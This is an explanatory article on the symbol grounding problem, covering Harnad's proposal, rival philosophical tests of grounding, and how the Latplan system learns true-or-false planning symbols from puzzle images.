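# The symbol grounding problem in systems that learn their own symbols

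## What the symbol grounding problem asks

The symbol grounding problem is the question of how the symbols a machine manipulates can mean something to the machine itself, and not only to the people who read them. It belongs to cognitive science and the philosophy of mind as much as to artificial intelligence. A symbol here is a discrete token, such as a word, a numeral or a label in a program, that a system combines with other tokens by rules and that stands for something, called its referent. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad gave the question its standard form in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), where he asked how the interpretation of a system's symbols could belong to the system, instead of being "parasitic on the meanings in our heads".

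Arithmetic is the simplest case. Harnad (2003), in an encyclopedia entry also titled *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, pointed out that the numeral "2" looks nothing like two-ness, and that the numerals in a running desk calculator are as meaningless as numerals on a page. People value the calculator because they can interpret its output as true statements about quantities, but that interpretation happens in their heads. Grounding is whatever would connect a symbol to its referent without an outside interpreter.

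A calculator's symbols can get their meaning from an outside reader. But if a mind is also nothing but a system of symbols, its symbols need a reader, that reader's symbols need another, and so on without end, as Harnad (1995) observed in *Grounding Symbolic Capacity in Robotic Capacity*. Yet people's thoughts do mean something to them. The 1990 article therefore limits the problem to models of the mind. An engineer who only wants an automated dictionary can ignore it, though Harnad suspected that robots and vision systems might perform better with grounded symbols.

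### What makes something a symbol system

Harnad took his definition of a symbol system from the theory of computation, and it is stricter than everyday usage. The system consists of arbitrary physical tokens, such as scratches on paper or events in a computer. It includes both atomic tokens and composite strings of them. Explicit rules, which are themselves tokens and strings of tokens, combine and recombine the tokens based only on their shape, never on their meaning. The whole system is also systematically interpretable, so someone can assign meanings to the parts and have all the combinations make sense together.

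A thermostat does not meet this definition. An observer can describe it as following the rule "turn on the furnace below 70 degrees", but the thermostat contains no such rule, and nothing in it can be broken into parts that could be used in other rules. Almost any isolated state of almost any machine can be given some interpretation. Harnad therefore emphasized composition and systematic interpretability, which are properties of a whole system.

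Systematic interpretability is not enough for meaning, because it guarantees only that somebody could read the symbols, not that the system has any access to what they are about. The philosopher John Searle had already illustrated this gap with a thought experiment in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980). A man who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room and receives batches of Chinese writing, together with rules in English for matching some shapes with others and handing shapes back. The rules are so good that his replies look exactly like those of a native speaker. He still understands none of the Chinese, and a computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks. Some critics answered that the understanding belongs to the whole room, including the rulebook. Searle replied that the man could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors, so that the whole system was inside him,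 and he would still know no Chinese.

### The Chinese/Chinese dictionary

Harnad's illustration replaces the room with a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Suppose an adult has to learn Chinese as a second language from this dictionary alone. Each entry leads only to more unknown characters, so the learner never finds out what any of them mean. Harnad called this version difficult. Codebreakers manage something like it with ancient scripts, but they rely on a first language, knowledge of how the world works, and guesses about what an ancient people would have written about.

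Harnad thought it would be impossible to learn Chinese from the dictionary without already having a first language. The learner would lack both things the codebreaker relied on, a known language into which to decode the characters and experience against which to check a guess. Harnad held that a purely symbolic model of the mind is really in this position. In a footnote, he added that the entire body of Chinese literature would help the learner no more than the dictionary does.

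*How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (Blondin Massé, Chicoisne and colleagues, 2008) illustrates the circle with a dictionary of 15 words, in which "good" means "not bad" and "bad" means "not good". Someone who knows neither word learns nothing from either entry. A reader who already knows "bad", "light", "not" and "thing" from some other source can work out "dark" (not light) and "good" (not bad), then "eatable" (good) and "fruit" (eatable thing). That reader can get no further, because "color" means "dark or light" and "or" is defined only as "or". A reader who also knows "or" can learn all the remaining words. The paper proves that, in general, a set of known words is enough to learn the rest of a dictionary exactly when it includes at least one word from every circle of definitions.

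Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues (2014) found in *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* that about 1% of the words in real English dictionaries are enough to define all the others, and that many different sets of that size will do. They ignored grammar and kept only the first meaning of each word, so the figure describes how dictionary definitions depend on one another, not how much a person would need in practice. Definitions also leave out information. The toy dictionary defines both "apple" and "tomato" as "red fruit", so a reader who had learned all 15 definitions still could not tell an apple from a tomato.

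### From "horse" to "zebra"

Defenders of the symbolic theory, including the philosopher Jerry Fodor, usually answered that symbols get their meaning when someone connects the system to the world "in the right way". Harnad thought this left out nearly all of the work, because picking out the things that symbols refer to is most of what a mind does. His own proposal builds up from the senses and rests on two abilities, discrimination and identification. Discrimination is judging whether two inputs are the same or different, and how different they are. Identification is giving one name to a class of inputs and treating them as equivalent.

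A horse casts a shape on the retina, and the system keeps an analog copy of it, which Harnad called an iconic representation. The system can tell two horses apart by laying one icon over another. But icons alone aren't enough to name them as horses, because horses cast endlessly many shapes, which blend into the shapes of mules and donkeys, and an icon doesn't mark the boundary between these categories.

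So the system has to filter its icons down to the invariant features that reliably separate horses from everything it might confuse with them. The result is a categorical representation. Evolution may have supplied a few of the detectors that pick out these features, but it could hardly have anticipated every category, so the system has to learn most of them from experience. It then attaches an arbitrary token, "horse", to the detector's output. A causal chain runs from the animal to the retina to the detector to the token, with no interpreter at any step.

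At this point "horse" is still not a symbol in the strict sense. A stock of names that a system merely produces on cue is, in Harnad's phrase, an "inert taxonomy". The names become symbols when the system can combine them into statements about categories, for instance:

"zebra" = "horse" & "stripes"

Someone who has learned to recognise horses and stripes, but has never seen a zebra, could use this string to identify one. "Zebra" inherits its grounding from "horse" and "stripes". With a few logical words such as "not" and "all", the rest of the language can be grounded in the same way. Harnad claimed only that some set of names must have a direct connection to the senses, not that "horse" must be one of them. The dictionary studies later roughly estimated the size of that set.

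The article closes with two tests. A system must satisfy the full definition of a symbol system, and it must be able to discriminate, identify and describe the things its symbols refer to. Harnad argued that if it passes both, its own abilities determine what its symbols mean. He conceded that passing would not guarantee any subjective experience of meaning.

### Why neural networks got the middle step

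Harnad acknowledged an obvious gap in his scheme, which does not explain how a system finds the invariant features. He proposed using neural networks, an approach then known as connectionism, because they were best at learning patterns from examples. A network would receive icons with feedback on their correct names, and would adjust the weights of features and combinations of features until it named the icons correctly. In his view, this would provide the link to referents that symbol systems lack, but a network could not recombine what it had learned into structured statements, as a symbol system can by freely combining its tokens. He was not committed to networks, and in his 1995 paper he describes them as only a candidate that might fail to scale up to human abilities.

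This division of labour is why learned symbols look like an answer. If a network can extract discrete tokens from raw images and pass them to a program that reasons with them, the tokens are causally connected to what the images show, and no programmer has to write down what they mean. However, the network in Harnad's 1990 scheme learned from a teacher's feedback which icons to call "horse", so its categories came from the teacher. A network that learns without labels needs no teacher, but nothing ensures that a person would recognise its categories.

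### Autoencoders, planners and the 8-puzzle

The usual tool for learning without labels is the autoencoder, a pair of networks trained together. The encoder *f* maps an input *x*, such as the pixels of an image, to an internal code *z* = *f*(*x*). The decoder *g* maps the code back to an image, *x̂* = *g*(*z*). Each component of *z* is a latent variable. Training adjusts both networks to reduce a measure of error called the loss, which here is the distance between *x* and *x̂*, typically the squared difference summed over all pixels. The code is normally much smaller than the image, so the encoder cannot copy every pixel and has to keep the information that lets the decoder rebuild the image.

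In an ordinary autoencoder, the latent variables can take any numerical value. In a discrete code, each variable can take only a few values. If those values are 0 and 1, the variable can serve as a proposition, a symbol that is either true or false of a given situation.

Propositions are what a symbolic planner needs. A planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from a starting state to a goal. A state is the set of propositions that are true at the moment. An action has preconditions, which must hold before anyone can perform it, and effects, which make some propositions true and others false. In the notation of *Differentiable Learning of Lifted Action Schemas for Classical Planning* (2026), performing action *a* in state *s* gives the new state

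*s′* = (*s* \ Del(*a*)) ∪ Add(*a*)

which means: strike out the propositions that the action makes false, then put in those that it makes true.

The 8-puzzle is an example. Eight tiles sit in a three-by-three frame with one gap, and a move slides a neighbouring tile into the gap. In *Classical Planning in Deep Latent Space*, Asai and Fukunaga (2017) spell out one such action, "slide-up". Its preconditions for moving tile 7 into the top left corner are that the corner is empty and that tile 7 is in the cell directly below. The action deletes both propositions and adds two others, that tile 7 is in the corner and that the cell below is empty. A planner with a full set of such descriptions can easily solve the puzzle. It would return the same plan if someone replaced "tile 7 is in the corner" with "q17" throughout. The word "tile" means something to the person who wrote the description, but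 the planner doesn't use that meaning.

In the image-based version, the system has to use legal moves to restore a photograph that has been cut into a three-by-three grid and scrambled. It learns from pairs of images, each showing the puzzle before and after a single move. It gets no description of the puzzle, so it isn't told that there are tiles, a grid or a gap. *Classical Planning in Deep Latent Space* (Asai, Kajino and colleagues, 2021) used this task to introduce Latplan, a system that learns its own propositions and actions and passes them to a standard planner. The paper's 8-puzzle experiments used tiles with handwritten digits instead, and its experiments on the larger 15-puzzle used the cut-up photograph.

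The puzzle's pieces can be arranged in 9! = 362,880 ways. Only half of these arrangements can reach any given goal, and those that can are at most 31 moves away. Eighteen true-or-false symbols can distinguish only 262,144 cases, so 19 are needed to give every arrangement its own code. That is far fewer than the 1,764 pixels in an image from the digit version, so a very compact set of symbols for the puzzle exists. However, a network may not find such a set, and its symbols may not stand for anything as simple as "tile 7 is in the corner".

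### Where a system's symbols can come from

A system can learn its symbols from images, as Latplan does. Asai and colleagues contrast this with systems that only attach referents to symbols supplied by people. They call those systems parasitic because a ready-made symbol already divides the observations into categories. They take the term from the philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi.

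A simulator can also supply the symbols. The Arcade Learning Environment, a widely used testbed of video games, gives every learning program a fixed list of joystick directions and buttons. The equivalent in the puzzle would be the list "up, down, left, right". A program given that list still has to learn what each move does, but it doesn't have to discover that there are four kinds of move.

People can also supply the names within rules and have the network learn what the names refer to. For example, someone might write the rule that a tile leaves a gap behind when it moves, and train a network to identify "tile" and "gap" from the pixels so that the rule holds. More than one interpretation of the pixels may satisfy the rule.

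The remaining source is human text, from which language models take their words ready-made. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that these models get around the grounding problem without solving it, since the people who wrote the text had already connected the words to the world. In *Language Writ Large*, Harnad (2024) also argued that ChatGPT lacks direct sensory grounding, though he was surprised by how much it can do without it. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), researchers remain deeply divided over whether language models understand what they read and write.

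Many systems mix these sources. Some start with action symbols and learn propositions from them, while at least one derives its action symbols from a vocabulary that people wrote. Asai and colleagues compared Latplan with 21 earlier methods for learning planning models, all of which took at least some of their symbols from outside the system.

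## What would count as grounding: the rival tests

Whether Latplan grounds the symbols it learns depends on what grounding requires, which researchers dispute. Part of the dispute is about the word. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) lists five relations called "grounding", including the link between one word and other words, and the link between a word and facts in a knowledge base. The symbol grounding problem concerns referential grounding, the paper's term for the connection between a representation and the thing in the world it represents. People who agree on this still apply different tests, and a system can pass one and fail another.

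### No meanings at the start and none from outside

The strictest test is the zero semantic commitment condition, which Taddeo and Floridi (2005) set out in *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem*. A system may not start with any meanings or receive them from outside. It may have any other resources, such as sensors, motors, memory and learning algorithms, provided that these are not semantic. The condition follows from Harnad's demand that the interpretation belong to the system. An explanation of how a system gets its meanings would be circular if it began with some already in place.

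Taddeo and Floridi reviewed eight proposed solutions from the preceding fifteen years and concluded that all of them fail. They think Harnad's proposal fails at the step where a neural network finds the invariant features. They imagine a robot called PERC that watches the world through a camera and arrives at the category "quadruped animal". If PERC's network learned under supervision, the category came from whoever chose the examples and corrected the answers. If the network learned without labels, they still think the category came from outside, because a designer chose the built-in biases and feature detectors it needs to reach the desired output. Someone also has to check after training whether the structure it found makes sense.

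People learn most of their words from other people too, so having a teacher can't be enough to make a meaning parasitic. The argument about labels still holds, because the condition is about how a system gets any meanings at all, and a child who learns the word "horse" already understands a good deal.

The argument about unlabelled learning is weaker. Designers of image networks often build in the assumption that neighbouring pixels belong together. This assumption isn't about quadrupeds or any other particular thing, so it looks like one of the computational resources that the condition allows. Some bias is also unavoidable, since a theorem about learned codes shows that the data alone do not determine the code. If every bias counted as a meaning, no learner could pass, not even an infant. Checking the network after training also doesn't change the categories it has learned.

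A defender could answer that designers usually train several versions of a network and keep the one whose output they like, so their judgement does affect which categories survive. That seems right where it applies, and it means that whether a system meets the condition depends on how its engineers developed it. For instance, it would matter whether they chose the number of latent variables by checking which setting gave them units that matched the tiles.

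Taddeo and Floridi also consider a way around their argument, modelled on the philosopher George Berkeley's view of general ideas. PERC could do without a general category and let one particular horse stand for all the others. They reply that something still has to group the horses, pick the representative, and determine that it represents horses because of its four legs and not its white coat. This last difficulty applies to any learned detector, with or without labels.

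### A robot that names its own movements

In a second paper, *A Praxical Solution of the Symbol Grounding Problem* (2007), Taddeo and Floridi described a system that they believed met their condition. They start from actions instead of perceptions. When a robot turns left, the turn puts it into an internal state, whether or not the robot had a reason to turn. Nobody has to interpret anything for this to happen, so the robot can use the state as the first meaning of a symbol.

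Their robot, FOTOC, consists of two machines. The first moves around a laboratory, and each interaction *e* with the surroundings, such as a turn or a light-sensor reading, puts it into a state *S* = *f*(*e*). The second works only with these states. It classifies them more coarsely, so that a 32-degree left turn becomes simply a left turn, and then searches its memory for the same state. If it finds a match, it reproduces the symbol stored with it. Otherwise it takes an unused symbol from its stock and stores the new pair. The symbol is thus a function of the state, *g*(*S*) = *g*(*f*(*e*)). If the second machine can't distinguish left turns from right turns, both get the same symbol, which an observer might translate as "turning".

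FOTOC also has to learn to use its symbols consistently. Taddeo and Floridi rely for this on Hebb's rule, the principle from neuroscience that connections between cells that are active together grow stronger. The earliest robots pair states with symbols arbitrarily, and the pairs they happen to use most become stable. One might object that the rule is itself a bias toward rewarding behaviour. Taddeo and Floridi answer with a scenario of artificial evolution, in which robots compete for energy in their own part of an environment and those that form stable pairs get more of it. No programmer scores the robots, which adapt to their surroundings. In a simulation, however, somebody has to decide where the energy goes. Taddeo and Floridi also assume an environment that already favours Hebb's rule, though they offer the scenario only as one possible route.

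Müller (2015), in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?*, argues that no system can meet the condition, including FOTOC. A symbol is something a system can use rightly or wrongly, so there has to be a standard of success, and that requires a goal. Taddeo and Floridi insist that the purpose of an action has no influence on the first meanings, so Müller asks whether FOTOC has goals. If it does, some results are better for it than others, which is the feature they objected to in rival robots. If it doesn't, FOTOC is no different from a sunflower turning toward the light, their own example of behaviour that needs no semantic resources, and nothing makes its tokens symbols. The design seems to support this second reading. Once the pairs are stable, FOTOC gives the same token to all the states it can't tell apart, so it can never apply the token wrongly.

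Müller adds that animals presumably acquired meaning over many generations, and that a ban on innate meanings appears to exclude this route as well.

Müller's own paper suggests a way out of the dilemma. He says that plants and single-celled organisms have goals but no semantics. If so, a designer could give a robot the goal of keeping its battery charged without giving it any meanings, and the condition could permit goals. Taddeo and Floridi would then have to withdraw some of their objections to rival robots and give up the claim that the first step is free of purpose. This weaker condition is more useful for judging learned systems, because it still excludes labels and ready-made vocabularies without ruling out every system that trains toward an objective.

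### Müller's easy problem

Müller would rather drop the condition and change the question. He borrows a distinction from the philosopher David Chalmers, who separated explaining what conscious creatures can do from explaining why they experience anything. For Müller, the hard problem of symbol grounding is how physics gives rise to meaning. Solving it would also require solving the problem of consciousness, because the experience of understanding is part of what people call understanding. The easy problem is how to explain the abilities and function that meaning provides, and reproduce them in artificial agents. Müller thinks only the easy problem is urgent, and would leave it to cognitive science.

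As a test, this resembles Harnad's requirement that a system be able to discriminate, identify and describe what its symbols refer to. But Müller doesn't list the abilities, and some ways of having an ability seem too trivial to count as grounding. A program could solve a given 8-puzzle by looking up each picture in a table of 181,440 entries, one for every arrangement from which the goal can be reached. It would always move correctly, yet few people would say that the entries mean anything to it. Müller's wording covers the function of meaning as well as the behaviour, so a defender could require that the symbols help produce the behaviour, with the same symbol used in many different decisions. That would exclude the table, but checking it requires looking inside the system as well as at what it does.

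Others think no list of abilities would be enough for grounding. Müller mentions Ezequiel Di Paolo and colleagues, who hold that existing artificial systems have no desires because they have no precarious life to maintain. Cojocariu's *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* (2023) likewise describes grounding as an achievement of organisms, found even in simple minds that deal with their environment without representing it. If this is right, experiments with symbol-learning programs can't show grounding, however well the programs perform. The experiments would still help answer the question that matters to an engineer, whether a program's symbol refers to what people think it does.

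### Robots that agree on colour words

Steels (2008), in *The symbol grounding problem has been solved, so what's next?*, argued that robots had already solved the problem. He blames much of the earlier debate on two senses of the word "symbol". A c-symbol is a symbol in the computer scientist's sense. In a language such as LISP, it is a memory address that leads to a printed name and any values, functions or properties associated with that name. An m-symbol, the sense used in the humanities and cognitive science, stands for something by convention and expresses a distinction that matters to its users. A program can contain hundreds of thousands of c-symbols without containing any m-symbols.

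For Steels, an m-symbol is grounded if there is a method for deciding whether an object fits the concept behind it, such as a classifier that runs on sensor data. By that definition, robots had grounded symbols in the early 1970s. Shakey, for example, could follow a command to go to the next room and approach the big pyramid in the corner. However, its designers had worked out what "big" and "pyramid" mean and programmed those definitions. Steels concluded that the real question is whether a robot can link symbols to objects on its own. He also rejects supervised learning as a solution, for much the same reason as Taddeo and Floridi.

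His evidence is a guessing game between two robots. They walk up to a table of colour samples, and one robot, picked at random, is the speaker and chooses a sample. It looks for a colour category, meaning a region around a prototype colour, that covers this sample and none of the others. If it has no such category, it adds a new prototype. Then it says its word for the category, or makes one up from syllables, such as "wabado", if it has none. The hearer looks up the word, applies its own category to the samples and points to one.

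If the hearer points to the right sample, both robots strengthen their link between the word and the category and weaken competing links. If the hearer points to the wrong one, both weaken the link they used. A hearer that doesn't know the word uses the outcome to guess its meaning. Robots use successful words more often, which makes those words more likely to succeed again, until the whole population shares a vocabulary.

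Steels measures grounding by the rise in successful games. Robots whose categories and words did not match would succeed only by chance, but a population of 20 came close to succeeding every time. Talking also made the agents' categories more alike. Agents that only practised telling the samples apart, without talking about them, learned to do so, but their categories varied much more from one agent to the next.

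Müller questions whether these games are a success for the robots themselves, since the programmers decided what counts as winning. He argues that the robots follow rules just as the man in Searle's Chinese room does, and that at best they model communication without actually communicating.

Steels responds by tracing such arguments to Searle's belief that meaning depends on the biochemistry of the brain. He points out that money does not depend on what coins are made of, and that everything kept going when the euro replaced the franc overnight. If meaning is like money, and consists in how the parts of a system interact, then a working model of it is an instance of it, whereas a simulation will never contain any meaning if meaning is like milk. Neither comparison settles the matter, though the robots' ability to point to real samples counts somewhat in favour of the money comparison. The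 programmers chose the game but not the colour categories or the words, which satisfies the weaker version of the zero semantic commitment condition, since that version permits goals.

Even so, success shows only that the robots' symbols match one another, not what they match in the world. Suppose both robots' cameras register dark blue as black. The robots can still win every game in which the two colours don't appear together, so we can't tell from the score whether their word means "black" or "black or dark blue".

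### "Horse", or "horse or cow on a dark night"

In the simplest theory of how a mental state could be about anything, a symbol stands for whatever reliably causes it. *Covariance II* discusses this theory under Fodor's name for it, the crude causal theory. It faces what philosophers call the disjunction problem. Boghossian, in *Naturalizing Content*, gives the example of a symbol that means "horse" but is sometimes set off by a horsey-looking cow, say on a dark night. According to the theory, the symbol then means "horse or cow", so a person who takes the cow for a horse has made no mistake. Every error becomes a correct use of a symbol with a broader meaning. The theory also assigns the wrong meaning in cases where there is no error. A thought about platypuses can lead someone to think about cows, but "cow" does not come to mean "cow or thought about platypuses".

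For a learned detector, the practical consequence is that nobody can calculate its error rate without first deciding what its output means.

One family of answers appeals to history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains them through biological functions. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped ancestral animals survive, so pumping is the function. A heart that has stopped still has that function, which is why doctors can call it defective. In the same way, a state could have the function of responding to horses, and its response to a cow would then be a mistake.

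Fred Dretske starts from information. On his account, a state indicates a horse if, under the prevailing conditions, the probability that a horse is present given the state is 1. A ringing doorbell indicates a visitor only as long as nothing else, such as a squirrel, rings doorbells. The state represents horses if some process recruited it because it indicated horses and caused a useful movement. Fodor doubted that any state is ever this reliable, even during recruitment.

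Ruth Millikan requires less reliability and looks at the system that uses the state. A frog flicks out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving, but this helped its ancestors only when the object was food, so on Millikan's theory the frog's visual state means "frog food". Karen Neander argues that the state means something like "small, dark, moving thing", because a frog's visual system can't react to an object's nutritional value and so evolution can't have favoured it for doing so. Nicholas Shea combines function with information. On his theory, a state represents the condition whose correlation with it directly explains how the system came to succeed at its task.

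So the rival tests give different answers for the same frog with the same history. Fodor took this as a reason to reject the whole approach. If flies and small dark moving things always went together in the frog's pond, snapping at either was equally useful. The usual reply is that selection is a causal process and can distinguish properties that always occur together, as it distinguishes the heart's pumping from its thumping. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most people accept this point, but it is not sufficient here, because detecting the dark thing and swallowing the food both helped the frog survive. Choosing between them requires a further principle, such as Millikan's or Neander's. Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, argues that none of the existing accounts solves the problem, and proposes another.

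Boghossian is more pessimistic, and holds that facts about function become indefinite at exactly the point where the disjunction problem needs them.

Fodor's own solution doesn't rely on history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* dates the first version to 1987. On his account, a symbol stands for the cause on which its other causes depend. Cows set off the symbol "horse" only because horses do. If horses stopped setting it off, cows would too, but if cows stopped, horses would still set it off. Boghossian replies that this works only if there is some possible situation in which horses alone would set off the symbol. Fodor had criticised his rivals for relying on such situations, because nobody knows how to describe one without mentioning what the symbol means.

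This would be little help in judging neural networks if evolution were the only kind of selection that counted. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several authors also count learning, though there is no agreement on how far to extend the idea. Training a network resembles selection, since it keeps the settings that reduce the loss and changes the others. If training counts, the loss plays the role for a network that survival plays for the frog, and what a unit means depends on what the training rewarded.

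### A name and a referent

The Latplan papers use a much more modest definition. Asai and colleagues define a symbol as a name paired with a referent, which a program can look up by the name, and grounding as the process of assigning referents to symbols. They take their definition of a symbol from LISP, and it is nearly the same as Steels's c-symbol.

Asai and colleagues use "referent" in an unusual sense, to mean a representation of a symbol's meaning inside the computer. The referent of a predicate symbol, such as "empty", is a function that returns true or false. The referent of an action symbol is a description of the action's preconditions and effects. The definition doesn't require the function for "empty" to return true when a cell really is empty. It also doesn't distinguish between referents that people wrote by hand and referents that a network learned, so a handwritten program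 can pass the test.

An earlier Latplan paper, *Towards Stable Symbol Grounding with Zero-Suppressed State AutoEncoder* (2019), describes grounding more strictly, as an unsupervised process that maps large, noisy, continuous inputs to compact, discrete symbols. Asai and colleagues repeat that description next to their formal definition. They also specify that Latplan grounds propositions and actions, out of at least six kinds of symbol in the standard planning language (objects, predicates, propositions, actions, problems and domains).

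One could object that the formal definition is too easy to satisfy. A program could meet it by computing a number from the exact pixels of each picture and using the digits as its propositions. Asai and colleagues also reject this scheme, but on grounds of usefulness, because it isn't robust and doesn't generalise to new pictures. Their definition covers only what a symbol consists of, and experiments are needed to show whether the symbol is useful.

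### One detector under five tests

Suppose an autoencoder has learned from unlabelled pictures of an 8-puzzle whose tiles are pieces of a photograph. One of its units outputs 1 when the top left cell is the gap, which looks like a black square, and 0 when the cell holds a tile. One tile shows a piece of night sky, and in dim pictures the unit also outputs 1 when that tile is in the cell. A planner treats the output as a proposition and proposes sliding a tile into that cell only when the output is 1.

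The selection-based test gives the least expected result. Training rewarded the autoencoder only for rebuilding pictures. The decoder used the unit's output, and it succeeded in painting the right pixels whenever a 1 went together with a black square in the corner, whether the square was a gap or a very dark tile. If training counts as selection, the unit therefore means "black square in the corner", and its 1 for the night-sky tile is not a mistake. Millikan's and Neander's theories agree here. If training had rewarded plans that work, Millikan's theory would give "gap", because a tile can only slide into an empty corner.

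| Test | What it requires | Verdict on the unit | Is a 1 for the night-sky tile an error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero semantic commitment condition | No meanings built in or supplied from outside | Fails for Taddeo and Floridi, because of the network's biases and the outside check; passes if biases and goals are not meanings | The condition doesn't settle this |
| Müller's easy problem | The abilities and function that meaning provides | Passes in part, since the unit helps the planner to solve puzzles | Yes, when it leads to an impossible move |
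| Steels's language game | Categories and words that agents develop themselves and use successfully with one another | Fails, since the unit has no part in any communication | Only if it made a game fail |
| Selection-based theories | A history in which the state persisted because of what it tracked | Passes if training counts as selection, with the meaning "black square in the corner" | No, but yes on Millikan's theory if training had rewarded working plans |
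| Name-plus-referent definition of Asai and colleagues | A name from which a program can look up a referent | Passes, since the unit has an index and a function that computes its value | No, because that function is the referent |

Suppose someone had trained the unit on pictures labelled "gap" and "tile" instead. It might give exactly the same output for every picture as before. It would then fail the zero semantic commitment condition in either version, because its categories came from a person, which makes their meaning parasitic. But the same labels would have led training to reward the unit for tracking the gap. On a selection-based theory, it would therefore have a definite meaning, "gap", and its response to the night-sky tile would be a mistake.

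## How a network turns images into true-or-false symbols

Latplan learns its propositions with a network called the state autoencoder, which encodes a picture as a row of bits. Bit 17 becomes the proposition "z17", which is true of a picture if the encoder sets that bit to 1.

Asai and colleagues wanted a code that can represent arrangements the network has never seen and that gives similar pictures of the same arrangement the same bits. The bits also have to contain enough information to redraw the picture, so that people can read the finished plan.

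### Why rounding fails

Training an ordinary autoencoder with latent variables between 0 and 1, and then rounding them, can lose information the decoder needs. A latent variable might be 0.41 for one arrangement and 0.47 for another, and the decoder can learn to draw a different picture for each, but rounding turns both values into 0. The decoder also wasn't trained on exact zeros and ones, so it can't restore the picture from them.

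Rounding inside the network during training instead stops the encoder from learning. A network learns by calculating how a tiny change in each weight would change the loss. A tiny change hardly ever pushes a value across the rounding threshold, so the calculated effect is zero almost everywhere. Engineers can make the calculation skip the rounding step, but Asai and colleagues say this gives less accurate networks than the method they chose.

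### The Binary Concrete function

That method replaces rounding with a function that starts out soft and becomes more like a switch as training goes on. For each bit, the encoder outputs a number *l*, which is positive if the picture favours "true" and negative if it favours "false". The network then computes

*z* = sigmoid((*l* + noise) / *τ*)

The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−*a*)), maps any number *a* to a value between 0 and 1. The noise is a random number from the logistic distribution. A program can produce it by drawing *u* uniformly between 0 and 1 and computing log *u* − log(1 − *u*). The temperature is *τ*.

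Suppose *l* is 2 and the noise is 0. At Latplan's starting temperature of 5, *z* is sigmoid(0.4), or about 0.60. At its final temperature of 0.5, *z* is sigmoid(4), or about 0.98. Latplan lowers the temperature gradually over the first 1,000 of its 2,000 passes through the training data. Early in training, small changes in the weights still affect the output, and by the end the decoder has been trained on values close to 0 and 1.

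If *l* is 2, the noise makes the bit false about 12% of the time, and if *l* is 0.1, almost half the time. The decoder can't use a bit that flips at random, so training drives *l* away from zero for the bits the decoder relies on. Training doesn't do this for bits the decoder doesn't use, so they can remain unstable. After training, Latplan drops the noise and the temperature and sets the bit to 0 if *l* is negative and to 1 otherwise.

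The loss for the state autoencoder has two parts:

loss = Σ (*x* − *x̂*)² / 2*σ*² + *β* Σ *D*(*q*, *p*)

The first sum is the usual squared error over the pixels, scaled by a constant *σ* of 0.1. The second runs over the bits. It compares *q*, the probability the encoder gives to a bit being true, with *p*, a probability that the designers fix in advance and call the prior. The constant *β* sets how much this second part counts. For one bit, the comparison is

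*D*(*q*, *p*) = *q* log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

This penalty is zero when *q* equals *p*. The usual prior is 0.5, which gives an undecided bit no penalty and a certain one a penalty of 0.69, whether true or false. The final version of Latplan sets the prior to 0.1. The penalty is then 0.11 for a bit that is certainly false and 2.30 for one that is certainly true, so a bit stays false unless making it true improves the picture enough to outweigh the added penalty. Asai and colleagues compare this to the convention in logic of treating a statement as false until something shows it to be true.

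Their later versions also add training terms for how well the system predicts the bits after a move, and train all the parts together, so the bits have to work for the planner as well as the decoder.

### How many bits a puzzle needs

A row of *F* bits has 2^*F* possible values. To give each state in a set *S* its own code, the network therefore needs

*F* ≥ log₂ |*S*|

The 8-puzzle has 181,440 reachable arrangements. The base-2 logarithm of that number is about 17.5, so giving each one a different code takes at least 18 bits, one fewer than if the unreachable arrangements were included. Asai and colleagues tried 50, 100 and 300 bits. The network with the best training score had 300 bits, 225 of which varied across the test pictures.

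They consider the most compact code hard to find and unnecessary. It could also be bad for planning. For example, numbering the arrangements from 0 to 181,439 in binary takes 18 bits, and the last bit would mean "this arrangement has an odd number". Sliding a tile could flip almost any combination of bits, depending on where the other tiles are, so no short list of effects would describe the move.

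A person encoding the 8-puzzle would more likely write one proposition for each piece in each cell. With nine pieces, counting the gap, and nine cells, there are 81 propositions, and every move changes exactly four of them. Latplan's code uses more propositions, and its average action sets about 6 to true and 53 to false, although many of the 53 were already false.

Asai and colleagues ran the same program on six picture puzzles, changing only settings such as the number of bits:

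| Puzzle | What the pictures show | States | Minimum bits | Bits in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-puzzle | Handwritten digits in a 3×3 grid | 181,440 reachable | 18 | 225 |
| 15-puzzle | A photograph of a mandrill, cut into a 4×4 grid | About 10 trillion reachable | 44 | 299 |
| LightsOut | A 5×5 grid of lights, where pressing one switches it and its neighbours | 33,554,432 | 25 | 35 |
| Twisted LightsOut | The same grid, distorted into a swirl | 33,554,432 | 25 | 63 |
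| Blocksworld | A realistic 3D scene with four coloured cylinders in stacks | 15,000 | 14 | 100 |
| Sokoban | A maze in which a player pushes stones | 23,363 | 15 | 103 |

LightsOut comes closest to its minimum number of bits, probably because its lights can be on or off in any combination. One bit per light is both the shortest code and the one a person would choose. In the sliding puzzles, two tiles can never share a cell, so the code a person would choose is very different from the shortest one.

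### One puzzle from picture to plan

For the 8-puzzle, a program that knows the rules draws before-and-after pictures of 5,000 moves, about half a percent of the 967,680 possible. Latplan trains on most of these pairs, then lists its propositions and describes its actions in a text file written in the standard planning language.

The simplest way to get an action is to compare the bits before and after a move. Suppose a pair of pictures gives 0011 and then 0101. The action's preconditions are that z0 and z1 are false and z2 and z3 are true. Its effects are to make z1 true and z2 false. A system that works only this way needs a separate action for every pair of pictures and can't plan with a move it hasn't seen, so later versions use a second network to group moves that have the same effects.

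A user now supplies two new pictures, one of a scrambled puzzle and one of the solved puzzle. The encoder turns the first into the starting state and the second into the goal. Fast Downward, an ordinary planner that has no access to the pictures, searches for actions that lead from one to the other. It returns a list of labels such as "a4" and "a398", which the user couldn't interpret. Latplan therefore works out the bits after each action and uses the decoder to turn them into pictures. The user sees a series of pictures in which one tile after another slides into place.

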